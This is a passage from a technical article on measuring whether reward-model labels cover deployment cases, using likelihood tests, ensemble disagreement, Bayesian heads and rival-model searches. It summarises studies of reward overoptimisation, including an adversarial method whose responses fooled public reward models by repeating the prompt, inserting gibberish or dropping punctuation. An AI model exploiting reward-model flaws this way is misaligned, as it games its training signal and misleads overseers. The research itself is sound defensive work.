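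The cut-off $\varepsilon$ does not determine $q$. Even if $\beta$ were exactly right, tokens with probability below $\varepsilon$ could have a combined probability of up to $\varepsilon$ times the vocabulary size. Miao and colleagues put typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. With 30,000 tokens and $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the limit is 3, which is no constraint because probabilities cannot exceed 1. With $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, it is 0.3% per token, which still allows a false-alarm rate of 59% for 300-token responses. Actual rates are probably far lower, but analysts have to measure them on held-out labelled responses.

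Dai and colleagues tried cut-offs from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$ in the training algorithm. The three middle values worked about equally well, and the two extremes gave slower improvement. They suggest that the largest cut-off rejects some supported tokens and the smallest accepts some unsupported ones. A cut-off that works for training may raise too many false alarms for monitoring, since training can tolerate many harmless rejections.

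Length also complicates the accuracy results. Standard reinforcement learning in these experiments drove responses close to the maximum length. At a constant $q$ of 0.1%, going from 100 to 400 tokens would raise the share of flagged responses from 10% to 33% with no change in the kind of text. Longer responses may therefore explain part of the growth in unsupported responses during training. The lower accuracy on unsupported responses may also partly reflect length, because reward models often overrate long answers. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of equal length would separate the effect of length from that of lacking support, but Dai and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

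### Competent answers to unfamiliar prompts

The token rule can miss new kinds of prompt, a limitation that Dai and colleagues acknowledge and leave for further study. The probability $\beta(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$ is conditional on the prompt, and ScoreLM never estimates how likely the prompt itself is. In variant B, the contract is part of $x$. Any good language model would assign high probability to the words of a competent review after such a prompt, so every token may stay above the cut-off.

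Pretraining makes this more likely. ScoreLM starts from a language model pretrained on a vast amount of text, and the labelled responses adjust its predictions with a weight of only 0.01. Dai and colleagues present this pretraining as an advantage because the method then needs no examples of unfamiliar responses. But the pretraining text probably includes legal writing, so $\beta$ can give a contract review high probability even though no labeller saw one. This makes $\beta$ closer to a measure of how plausible a text is under a language model than of whether the labels cover it.

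Estimating the probability of the prompt as well would address part of the problem. But it would also bring back a stronger length effect, because long documents contain thousands of tokens with little information about the task, and these tokens would dominate the score.

### Why unfamiliar text can have a high likelihood

It seems natural to score a whole response by its negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, under a model of the labelled responses. Yet unfamiliar data can have a higher likelihood than the data the model learned from, even when the model is perfect. For data from a distribution $Q$ and a model that matches the labelled distribution $P$ exactly, the average log-likelihood is

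$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(z)]=-H(Q)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

Here $H(Q)$ is the entropy of $Q$, which is low when its cases are predictable. The average log-likelihood of labelled data is $-H(P)$. The KL divergence lowers the average for deployment data, as intended, but deployment data still have the higher average whenever $H(Q)$ is lower than $H(P)$ by more than the divergence.

A coin that lands heads 90% of the time shows how large the effect can be. The most probable sequence of 300 tosses is all heads, which is about $4\times10^{28}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 270 heads and 30 tails. But the coin usually produces sequences with about 30 tails, because there are so many of them. All heads would come up about once in 50 trillion sets of 300 tosses. A detector that flags low-probability sequences would still score 300 heads as the most normal result.

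Repetitive text is the counterpart of an all-heads sequence of coin flips. Once a sentence has appeared several times, a language model usually predicts the next repetition with high confidence, so the tokens become more probable as the response gets worse. Total likelihood then falls less per token, and a rule based on single improbable tokens flags nothing in the repeated part. This failure is realistic, since severe repetition is one of the faults that Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for in exploited reward models.

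The Mahalanobis test has a similar weakness because it flags only large distances. Suppose reinforcement learning makes an assistant's answers more uniform, so that each of 128 features keeps its mean but its standard deviation halves. The average $d^2$ falls from 128 to 32, and the test flags almost nothing. The average log-density under the reference distribution rises by 48 nats, although a classifier could easily tell the two samples apart. Flagging unusually small distances as well would catch this case, since with 128 normally distributed features only 1% of reference responses have a $d^2$ below about 94.

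Comparing the likelihood with that of a background model removes much of the effect of predictability. The score becomes

$$\log p_{\text{background}}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{labels}}(y\mid x),$$

where the background model could be the same language model before it trained on the labelled responses. Repetition is about equally predictable for both models, so it largely cancels. The difference is an estimated log density ratio between general text and the labelled responses, with the advantage that analysts can compute it from two sets of token probabilities.

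The background model determines what counts as unfamiliar. If training on the labels made labelled responses more probable, a repeated sentence, which scores near zero, scores higher than they typically do. A contract review could also stand out, since it would score near zero if that training left its probability unchanged. But if the language-modelling term has a weight as small as 0.01, the two models may hardly differ even on labelled responses. The score would then be close to zero for every case and could not separate them.

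## Disagreement between reward models

Analysts can train several reward models on the same labels and measure how much their scores for a response differ. This spread is called ensemble disagreement, and computing it requires neither a comparison with reference data nor a deployment sample. Models that fit the labels should give similar scores where the labels determine the reward. Elsewhere the models extrapolate, and their scores may differ.

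Comparing reward models is meant to separate epistemic uncertainty, which more labels could remove, from noise in the labels. A single reward model cannot do this. If it gives the first of two responses a 50% chance of being preferred, people may be evenly split, or the model may have learned nothing relevant to the question. If five models all predict 50%, an even split is the likelier explanation. If their predictions range from 10% to 90%, the average may still be 50%, but the labels leave the true preference rate uncertain.

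Reward models that fit the same labels agree where the labels determine the reward, but nothing makes them differ elsewhere, so five models can make the same wrong guess and show no disagreement.

### The spread and its sources

With $K$ reward models $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the usual estimates of the reward and its uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, writes them as

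$$\bar r(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y),\qquad u(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

If the five reward models in an ensemble give scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.16. Scores of 1, 3, −1, 2 and 0 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.58. With only five models, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, it typically differs by about a third from the value a very large ensemble would give.

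Repeating the same training run produces the same reward model, so the developer has to vary something between ensemble members. The options differ in the resources they require and in how similar the members remain.

| What differs between members | What all members share |
|---|---|
| Random seed for the new output layer and the order of the data | Labels and pretrained model |
| Resampled labels | Pretrained model and many of the labels |
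| Small output layers (heads) on one frozen language model | Labels and every internal feature |
| Adapters, which are small trainable corrections to each layer | Labels and pretrained weights |
| Pretraining seed | Labels, architecture and pretraining corpus |

Dropout is a variant that takes less compute because it needs only one trained model. It repeats the calculation with different random parts of the network switched off, which gives a different score each time. Using multiple heads also takes little compute, since one pass through the language model produces all the scores. Pretraining each model separately takes the most compute, and few developers can afford it at the size of current models.

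### Centring the scores

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the comparisons between responses, so each reward model in an ensemble may learn a different constant. Suppose one model scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 8 and 6. The models agree on which response is better, but the sample standard deviation of their scores for the first response is about 3.5. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble, a common way to be cautious, would use the first model's score for both responses.

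Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, address this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\eta\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)+r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The penalty pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite values, so both models in the example would move towards 1 and −1. *RewardUQ* uses the same kind of penalty and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

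However, the penalty applies only to prompts in the training data, so on a contract prompt in variant B, the constants again depend on how each model extrapolates. The spread across models of the difference $r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)$ is a safer measure because the constants cancel. To score a single response, analysts can subtract each model's average score over several responses to the same prompt before measuring the spread.

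Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models with identical settings on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. Each model is a linear head on the same frozen language model, Gemma-2B-IT. The table gives the average variance in reward across the ten models, on a scale from 1 to 20, for each of the four parts of RewardBench.

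| Part of RewardBench | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat (hard) | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the ensemble members' errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the variance of the score difference would be twice that of a single score. On reasoning questions it is about a fiftieth of a single score's variance, so nearly all the variation there comes from constants that don't affect preferences. Centring also changes which cases look uncertain. Chat has the lowest variance of the four categories in raw scores but the highest in score differences.

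In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) plot the scores that one answer about who created Superman received from what appear to be the same ten models. The scores vary widely, but they are raw, so constants that differ between models may account for much of the variation.

### A feature that never differs within a pair

A linear reward with two features shows where the spread comes from. Let $a$ measure some quality that varies within labelled pairs, and let $b$ be 1 if the response cites sources and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier example, either both responses in a labelled pair cite sources or neither does. The reward is $r=\theta_a a+\theta_b b$, and the predicted preference for a pair depends only on

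$$r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)=\theta_a\,(a^+-a^-).$$

The loss does not depend on the weight $\theta_b$, so its gradient with respect to $\theta_b$ is zero and training leaves the weight at its starting value.

If every ensemble member starts with $\theta_b=0$, they all finish training with $\theta_b=0$ and agree exactly on the value of citing sources, although the true weight could be 5 or −5. Shuffling the data does not make them disagree, and neither does resampling the labels, because a resample contains only pairs from the original labels.

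Now suppose each member draws its starting weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The members keep these weights, so the spread of their scores is about $s|b|$. This disagreement correctly indicates that the scores of responses that cite sources are uncertain, but its size depends on $s$, which the developer chose. Doubling $s$ doubles the disagreement, while collecting a thousand times as many labels of the same kind would not change it.

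Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks $\theta_b$ towards zero in every member and eventually removes even this disagreement. *RewardUQ* therefore uses a different penalty for its ensembles of heads, which grows as each head's weights move away from their random initial values.

The argument is exact only for linear heads on fixed features. Fine-tuning each member's whole network on other pairs also changes its internal features, which can increase or reduce disagreement between the models in ways the example does not capture.

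### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head gives an explicit answer without training several models. Write $z$ here for the embedding that a frozen language model computes for a prompt and response, and let the reward be $\theta\cdot z$. Before training, the method assumes that each weight is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. After training, it approximates the distribution of the weights by a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights with covariance $H^{-1}$, where

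$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,d_id_i^{\top}+\lambda I,\qquad d_i=z_i^+-z_i^-.$$

The factor $w_i=p_i(1-p_i)$ depends on the model's probability $p_i$ for the labelled choice, and is largest, at 1/4, when the model is undecided. The standard deviation of the reward is then

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}.$$

In the example, no $d_i$ has a component along $b$, so $H$ is diagonal and

$$u^2=\frac{a^2}{\lambda+\sum_i w_i(a_i^+-a_i^-)^2}+\frac{b^2}{\lambda}.$$

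A response with $a=0$ has an uncertainty of $|b|/\sqrt\lambda$. For example, with 20,000 pairs whose responses differ by 1 in $a$, $w_i=0.2$ and $\lambda=1$, the uncertainty is 0.016 for a response with $a=1$ and $b=0$, and 1 for a response with $a=0$ and $b=1$. More labels of the same kind reduce the first uncertainty but not the second.

The second number still depends on the assumed $\lambda$. An ensemble randomly initialized with standard deviation $1/\sqrt\lambda$ would give the same value on average, and changing $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 would lower it to 0.1. Dividing $u$ by its value before training, $\sqrt{z^{\top}z/\lambda}$, is more informative because it gives the fraction of the initial uncertainty that remains. This fraction is exactly 1 for citing sources, whatever $\lambda$ is, and 0.016 for $a$.

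To compare the methods, suppose labellers judge 20 extra pairs that differ only in whether the response cites sources, and their choices split 10 to 10. These labels should reduce uncertainty about $\theta_b$. The table gives the spread for a response with $a=0$ and $b=1$ after full training without weight decay, with $s=1$ and $\lambda=1$.

| Method | No pair differs in $b$ | 20 pairs differ in $b$ |
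|---|---|---|
| Resampled labels, all starts at zero | 0 | 0.45 |
| Same labels, random starts | 1 | 0 |
| Resampled labels, random starts | 1 | 0.45 |
| Bayesian linear head | 1 | 0.41 |

An ensemble needs both resampling and random starts to behave like the Bayesian head. Resampling alone gives the wrong order, because disagreement rises as labels are added. Random starts alone give the right order, but disagreement falls to zero after 20 labels, which is far too soon.

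With the Bayesian head, features that depend only on the prompt never differ within a pair, so they have the same effect on $H$ as $b$, and $u$ is large for harmless reasons. Replacing $z$ with the difference between two responses' embeddings fixes this.

The scale of $\lambda$ also matters. Training often minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda'}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, while $H$ sums the contributions of all $n$ pairs, so the matching value is $\lambda=n\lambda'$. *RewardUQ* uses the same symbol in both formulas. With 20,000 pairs, mistakenly using $\lambda'$ in $H$ would make the uncertainty along $b$ about 141 times too large.

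Its implementation also leaves out the factors $w_i$ to save computation, following earlier work. Because each $w_i$ is at most 1/4, leaving them out at least halves the uncertainty in well-covered directions and does not affect $b$.

Like any comparison in a feature space, the method cannot tell contract reviews from summaries if the embedding merges them.

### Whether disagreement predicts error

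Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether ensemble members disagree most where they are most wrong. They copied a pretrained language model (117 million to 1.3 billion parameters), gave each copy a randomly initialized output layer, and fine-tuned the whole copy on comparisons between summaries. Each member weighted each label 0 or 2 with equal probability, so it trained on about half of the labels.

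Measuring the error requires the true probability that people would prefer one summary over another, which is unknown. Gleave and Irving therefore trained an oracle, a reward model fitted to the full set of human comparisons, and drew new labels from its predicted probabilities. They measured the error on a pair as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities. These depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so any constant that a member adds to every reward for that prompt cancels.

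The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of 3 reward models and at most 0.36 for an ensemble of 42, which explains about 13% of the variance. Resampling the labels helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Using disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label produced a reward model no better than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

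Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. They extrapolate from their results to suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough. Their test data were mostly the same kind of summaries as the training data, so coverage probably varied little from pair to pair. The result is better evidence about ranking familiar cases by error than about detecting a new task.

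*RewardUQ* focuses on a different property, calibration, which is the match between predicted probabilities and people's actual choices. It compared ensembles of small neural heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout in a language model tuned directly on preferences, and the Bayesian linear head. It trained them on three preference data sets ranging from about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench.

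Each method gives every response an interval $\bar r\pm\beta u$, where $\beta$ is a scaling factor. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With $\beta=2$, rewards of 2 and 1 that each have $u=0.3$ give intervals of 1.4 to 2.6 and 0.4 to 1.6, which overlap, so the prediction is not confident. The study ranks methods by a score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

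The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of neural heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been tuned as a reward model, but did worse than adapters and dropout when it had not. Calibration was similar across methods in the two models the study examined in detail.

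None of this tests whether $u$ rises outside the labels' support. Calibration error averages over many cases, so a small unfamiliar group barely affects it. If 2% of pairs concern contracts, and the model is 90% confident on them but right only half the time, they add at most 0.8 percentage points to the error. The error *RewardUQ* reports for its upper and lower bounds has a further weakness, because it doesn't penalize bounds that are too wide. The ranking score partly makes up for this by rewarding confidence.

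### Penalising disagreement during training

Most of the evidence in favour of ensembles comes from training assistants. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) measured overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, to label pairs of the starting policy's responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds.

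They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The simplest test was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the assistant writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, they saw no overoptimisation with the minimum or the variance penalty, but the mean did overoptimise when the labels were noisy. All three methods beat the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, although the largest gain reported in the paper's abstract is 70%.

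Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum and penalising variance both reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger and noticeably reduced performance. Taking the minimum also did better than standard training in Dai and colleagues' comparison for Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, described above.

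Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models disagreed. When they trained the assistant on the mean reward, the variance between the five models' scores rose almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5 times with noisy ones. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. Reinforcement learning therefore pushed the assistant towards responses that the models scored differently, and a rise in disagreement can help detect this shift. The variance also started much higher with noisy labels, so a threshold chosen for one data set may not suit another.

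The gold model both generated the labels and scored the results, which makes the experiment clean but leaves out systematic bias in human labels. Human labellers may, for example, consistently prefer long or confident answers. Every reward model in the ensemble would learn that bias, and the experiment could not detect it because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth.

More recent results depend heavily on how training uses the disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues trained 20 reward heads on a shared 1-billion-parameter language model. Their method subtracts a baseline for each prompt and divides the reward by its variance, which gives little weight to uncertain rewards. They measured how often the trained assistant was worse than the starting one according to a gold reward model. For an assistant based on Qwen2.5-7B, this happened in 28% to 64% of cases with standard training, depending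 on how far training could move the assistant from its start. The range was 27% to 62% when training subtracted 0.1 times the variance, as Coste and colleagues had done, and 5% to 7% when it divided by the variance.

On a smaller assistant, Pythia-1.4B, the methods were nearly equal when training had to stay close to the starting model. At the loosest limit, the figure was 25% for dividing by the variance and 38% for standard training. On the larger assistant, dividing by the variance helped greatly and subtracting it hardly helped at all, although both methods used the same ensemble and variances. Such experiments test the training rule as much as the disagreement, so a failure does not show that the disagreement carried no information.

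### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured overoptimisation, but they used human labels and looked for errors that ensembles miss. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task at each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful dialogues, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

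The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. For Reddit summaries at the largest model size, it averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time on both Reddit summaries and dialogue. Reinforcement learning lowered the agreement between models further. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more than models with different ones, and gave each other's picks scores that were too high.

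Reward model ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries with the largest models, choosing the best of several answers by the ensemble's mean reward beat the starting policy 90% of the time with separately pretrained members and 87.3% with members that shared pretraining. An average single reward model reached 85.3%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same labels, so it may share some of their errors. Judging with PaLM 2, which had not seen those labels, showed more overoptimisation.

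Some faults appeared in every member of the ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with three members individually, and with the ensemble, about 50% of answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, while news summaries became shorter and lost numerical details. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

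The rise in lists from 8% to 50%, a density ratio of about 6, is weaker evidence of missing support than it seems. Half of the dialogue data, about 22,000 pairs, went to training the reward models, so the labels included roughly 3,500 answers in list form. If only the format had changed, the new lists would lie well inside the support, and low disagreement would be the correct result for a coverage test, even though the reward was wrong, or at least distorted. The summaries that doubled in length are a better candidate for a shared error outside the labels, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure how many labelled summaries were that long.

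A simple model shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each member's error on a case has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[u^2]=(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar r-r^*)=\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big)\sigma^2.$$

If each reward model's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho=0.9$, the typical spread among five models' scores is $0.32\sigma$, but their mean has a typical error of about $0.96\sigma$. Going from 5 models to 42 lowers that error only to $0.95\sigma$ and leaves the typical spread unchanged. With normally distributed errors, taking the minimum of five scores instead of the mean lowers the reward by about $0.37\sigma$ on average, so if the models share an error that overrates a response by $\sigma$, the minimum still overrates it by about $0.63\sigma$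 on average.

Analysts cannot estimate $\rho$ from the members' scores, because adding the same error to every score does not change the spread. They need judgements on the cases in question.

Ensemble disagreement is most informative when it is high. If models fit the same labels but give very different centred scores, then those labels, together with the shared architecture and pretraining, did not determine the reward. Low disagreement is much weaker evidence that the labels cover the case, because the models may agree only because they share an assumption, which could be right or wrong.

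### Searching for responses that split the models

Since high disagreement is the informative outcome, it makes sense to look for it instead of waiting for it to appear. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model by reinforcement learning to write such responses, a method they call Adv-RM. Given a target reward model $R_1$ and a second reward model $R_2$, the training reward is

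$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\quad\text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the starting policy's answers to the prompt, and $\lambda$ here is a weight of 8 to 12. Responses that miss this threshold receive a much lower reward. The method therefore looks for responses that the target model rates as better than usual and the second model rates as bad.

In their first experiment, Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models with different seeds on the same labels from a gold reward model. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05, which fits the weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found on familiar summaries. On responses from the search, it was −0.70. However, they use one symbol both for the spread and for $R_1-\lambda R_2$. If they used the latter here, the −0.70 may partly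 reflect the second model's ability to recognise bad answers.

They then attacked three leading public reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges compared 50 pairs of responses for each method. An attack counted as successful if the target model preferred the response that the judges thought was worse.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary overoptimisation | Replacing words with synonyms |
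|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The three reward models had different faults. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, which suggests that reward models built separately share fewer errors than copies of one model trained with different seeds.

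The models in the second experiment learned from different data, so a disagreement between them may reflect different labels instead of a gap in the target's own labels. The first experiment is the better design for testing the support of one labelled sample, because its two models were trained on the same labels.

The search also produces training data. Bukharin and colleagues kept responses on which the reward models' disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy. They paired about 1,000 of them with ordinary answers, marked the ordinary answer as preferred, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded, and reinforcement learning could run two to three times as long before quality declined. The procedure took about three times the computing time of standard training. Nobody checks the new labels, which saves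 labeling work, but they rest on the assumption that an answer the models disagree about is worse than the ordinary one.

As Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, the method can miss a response that all the reward models wrongly score highly. It varies the responses but keeps the models fixed, so it can only find gaps where those two models happen to disagree. The alternative is to vary the models as well, by training them to fit the labels but disagree elsewhere.

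## Searching for rewards that fit the labels but differ in deployment

A more direct test keeps the deployment sample fixed and trains a second reward model to fit the labels as well as the first but disagree with it on the deployment cases. If this succeeds, the labels can't determine which model to trust on those cases. Members of an ordinary ensemble may share assumptions, and training a model to disagree also tests whether the labels require those assumptions.

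A second reward model that fits the labels can also differ from the first because it has memorised the deployment cases, so disagreement alone is weak evidence that those cases fall outside the support of the training labels. Analysts therefore run the same search on held-out labelled cases, with the labels hidden, and check whether disagreement is easier to produce on the deployment sample.

### Classifiers trained to disagree

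In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) built such a test for classifiers, called the Detectron. It takes a trained classifier $f$, labelled data and $m$ unlabelled deployment cases.

1. Train a copy of $f$ on the labelled data, with an extra loss for agreeing with $f$ on the deployment cases.
2. Remove the cases on which the copy now disagrees with $f$, and train another copy against the rest. Stop after five copies.
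3. Record the share of the $m$ cases on which at least one copy disagreed with $f$.
4. Repeat these steps 100 times with $m$ held-out labelled cases in place of the deployment cases. Raise an alarm if the deployment share exceeds the 95th percentile of these 100 shares.

Each deployment case has a weight of $1/(m+1)$, so all of them together count for less than one labelled case. This is meant to ensure that no amount of disagreement justifies getting one more label wrong. When there are only two possible answers, the extra loss is the ordinary training loss with $f$'s answer reversed. Ginsberg and colleagues also stopped training a copy when its accuracy on fresh labelled data fell by more than 5%.

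The experiments covered three shifts: new photographs of the same ten kinds of object, tissue slides from a different hospital, and heart patients' records from other countries. Each made the original classifier noticeably worse. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which each test detected the shift, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%.

| Shift | Deployment cases | Detectron | Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble | Classifier two-sample test |
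|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 37% | 23% | 3% |
| Photographs | 50 | 83% | 74% | 4% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 97% | 10% | 11% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 96% | 13% | 59% |
| Heart patients | 10 | 24% | 2% | 15% |
| Heart patients | 50 | 82% | 32% | 98% |

The Detectron's advantage is largest with very few cases. On the heart data, the ordinary two-sample test overtakes it at 50. With 50 cases, a variant that uses the entropy of the copies' averaged predictions instead of the disagreement rate detected the heart shift in every trial.

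Every deployment case in these trials came from the shifted source, but in variant B of the running example, only 2% of deployment cases are contract reviews. Suppose the rivals contradict the reward model on every contract pair and on 10% of ordinary pairs. They then contradict it on 11.8% of deployment pairs overall, 1.8 points more than on held-out labelled pairs. If sampling noise is the only source of variation, the deployment share typically varies by about 0.7 points with 2,000 cases, and the test would usually raise an alarm. With 200 cases, it varies by about 2.1 points, and the test would usually miss the contracts.

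### From disagreement to a bound on error

A rival can also limit how wrong the first model might be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the disagreement discrepancy between a classifier $h$ and a rival $h'$ as

$$\Delta(h,h')=\Pr_Q[h\neq h']-\Pr_P[h\neq h'].$$

If $h'$ gave the correct answer to every case, $\Delta(h,h')$ would be exactly the rise in $h$'s error from the labelled data to deployment. The correct answers in deployment are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a rival to make $\Delta$ as large as possible and assume that the correct answers would not make it larger. Under this assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

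$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_P(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_L+4n_D)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_L n_D}},$$

where hats mark estimates from $n_L$ labelled and $n_D$ deployment cases held out of the search. Suppose a reward model misranks 20% of ordinary pairs, and the best rival contradicts it only on the 2% of deployment pairs that concern contracts. With 2,000 held-out cases on each side and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is $20\%+2\%+7.6\%=29.6\%$. The actual error in the earlier calculation was 20.6%.

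Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 collections of image data with many kinds of shift. For classifiers with ordinary training, it held in 98.9% of cases when the rival was a linear function of the classifier's outputs. Four methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data predicted an error at least as high as the true one in only 12% to 30% of cases. Because the bound is more cautious, its predictions were further from the true error, by 15 points on average compared with 7 to 11 for the other methods.

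The bound held in only 75% of cases for classifiers whose training had made labelled and deployment features hard to tell apart, because the search finds little disagreement for these classifiers even when they are wrong.

The search also depends on its loss function, because a count of disagreements has no useful gradient and both methods minimise a smooth substitute instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two possible answers, minimising either substitute can miss the largest disagreement, even with unlimited data, which makes the error bound too low. The problem does not arise with two answers, so it does not affect preferences between two responses unless labellers can also mark a tie. When Marchant and colleagues repeated the image experiments, the bound failed more often than the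 stated probability at small $\delta$, so a bound computed with $\delta=0.01$ is weaker than a 99% guarantee.

### The search for rival rewards

For reward models, the search becomes an optimisation problem. Let $\hat r$ be the trained reward model, $L$ its loss on the labels, and $(x_j,y_{j1},y_{j2})$ the deployment pairs for $j=1,\dots,m$. The analyst looks for the rival $r'$ in some class of functions $\mathcal H$ that solves

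$$\max_{r'\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Big|\sigma\big(r'(x_j,y_{j1})-r'(x_j,y_{j2})\big)-\sigma\big(\hat r(x_j,y_{j1})-\hat r(x_j,y_{j2})\big)\Big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(r')\le L(\hat r)+\varepsilon.$$

The objective is the average change in the predicted preference. It uses differences in score, so any constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels. Counting reversed choices would be simpler, but nearly tied pairs could dominate the count because a tiny change in the reward can reverse them.

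Labellers contradict each other, so no reward fits the labels perfectly, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ has to reflect how much extra loss could be due to chance. For a single uncertain weight, the standard 95% criterion allows the loss summed over all labels to rise by 1.92. Averaged over 20,000 labels, that gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0001.

In variant A, suppose the reward model ranks the 20 contract pairs correctly by a margin of 2. A rival that reverses those rankings adds about 2 to the loss on each pair, or about 40 in total, which is far over the limit. In variant B, reversing the ranking of contracts adds nothing to the loss.

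In practice, a developer can run the search with Ginsberg and colleagues' weighting. They add the deployment pairs to the training data with $\hat r$'s preferences reversed, give each added pair a weight of $1/(m+1)$, and train a copy of the reward model on the combined data.

The published experiments give only indirect evidence that this would work on preference labels, because Ginsberg and colleagues, Rosenfeld and Garg, and Marchant and colleagues all used images or medical records. Ginsberg and colleagues left models that output a number to future work, although a reward model that predicts choices between two responses can be treated as a two-class classifier. Bukharin and colleagues ran an adversarial search on reward models, but they optimised the responses rather than a rival reward model.

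### One feature that the labels leave free

We can illustrate the search with the linear reward from the previous section, $r=\theta_a a+\theta_b b$, where $a$ measures quality and $b$ is 1 if a response cites sources. No labelled pair differs in $b$. Suppose training gives $\theta_a=1$ and $\theta_b=0$. Of 2,000 deployment pairs, 200 contain one response that cites sources and one that does not. The citing response's quality is higher by 1 in half of those 200 pairs and lower by 1 in the other half.

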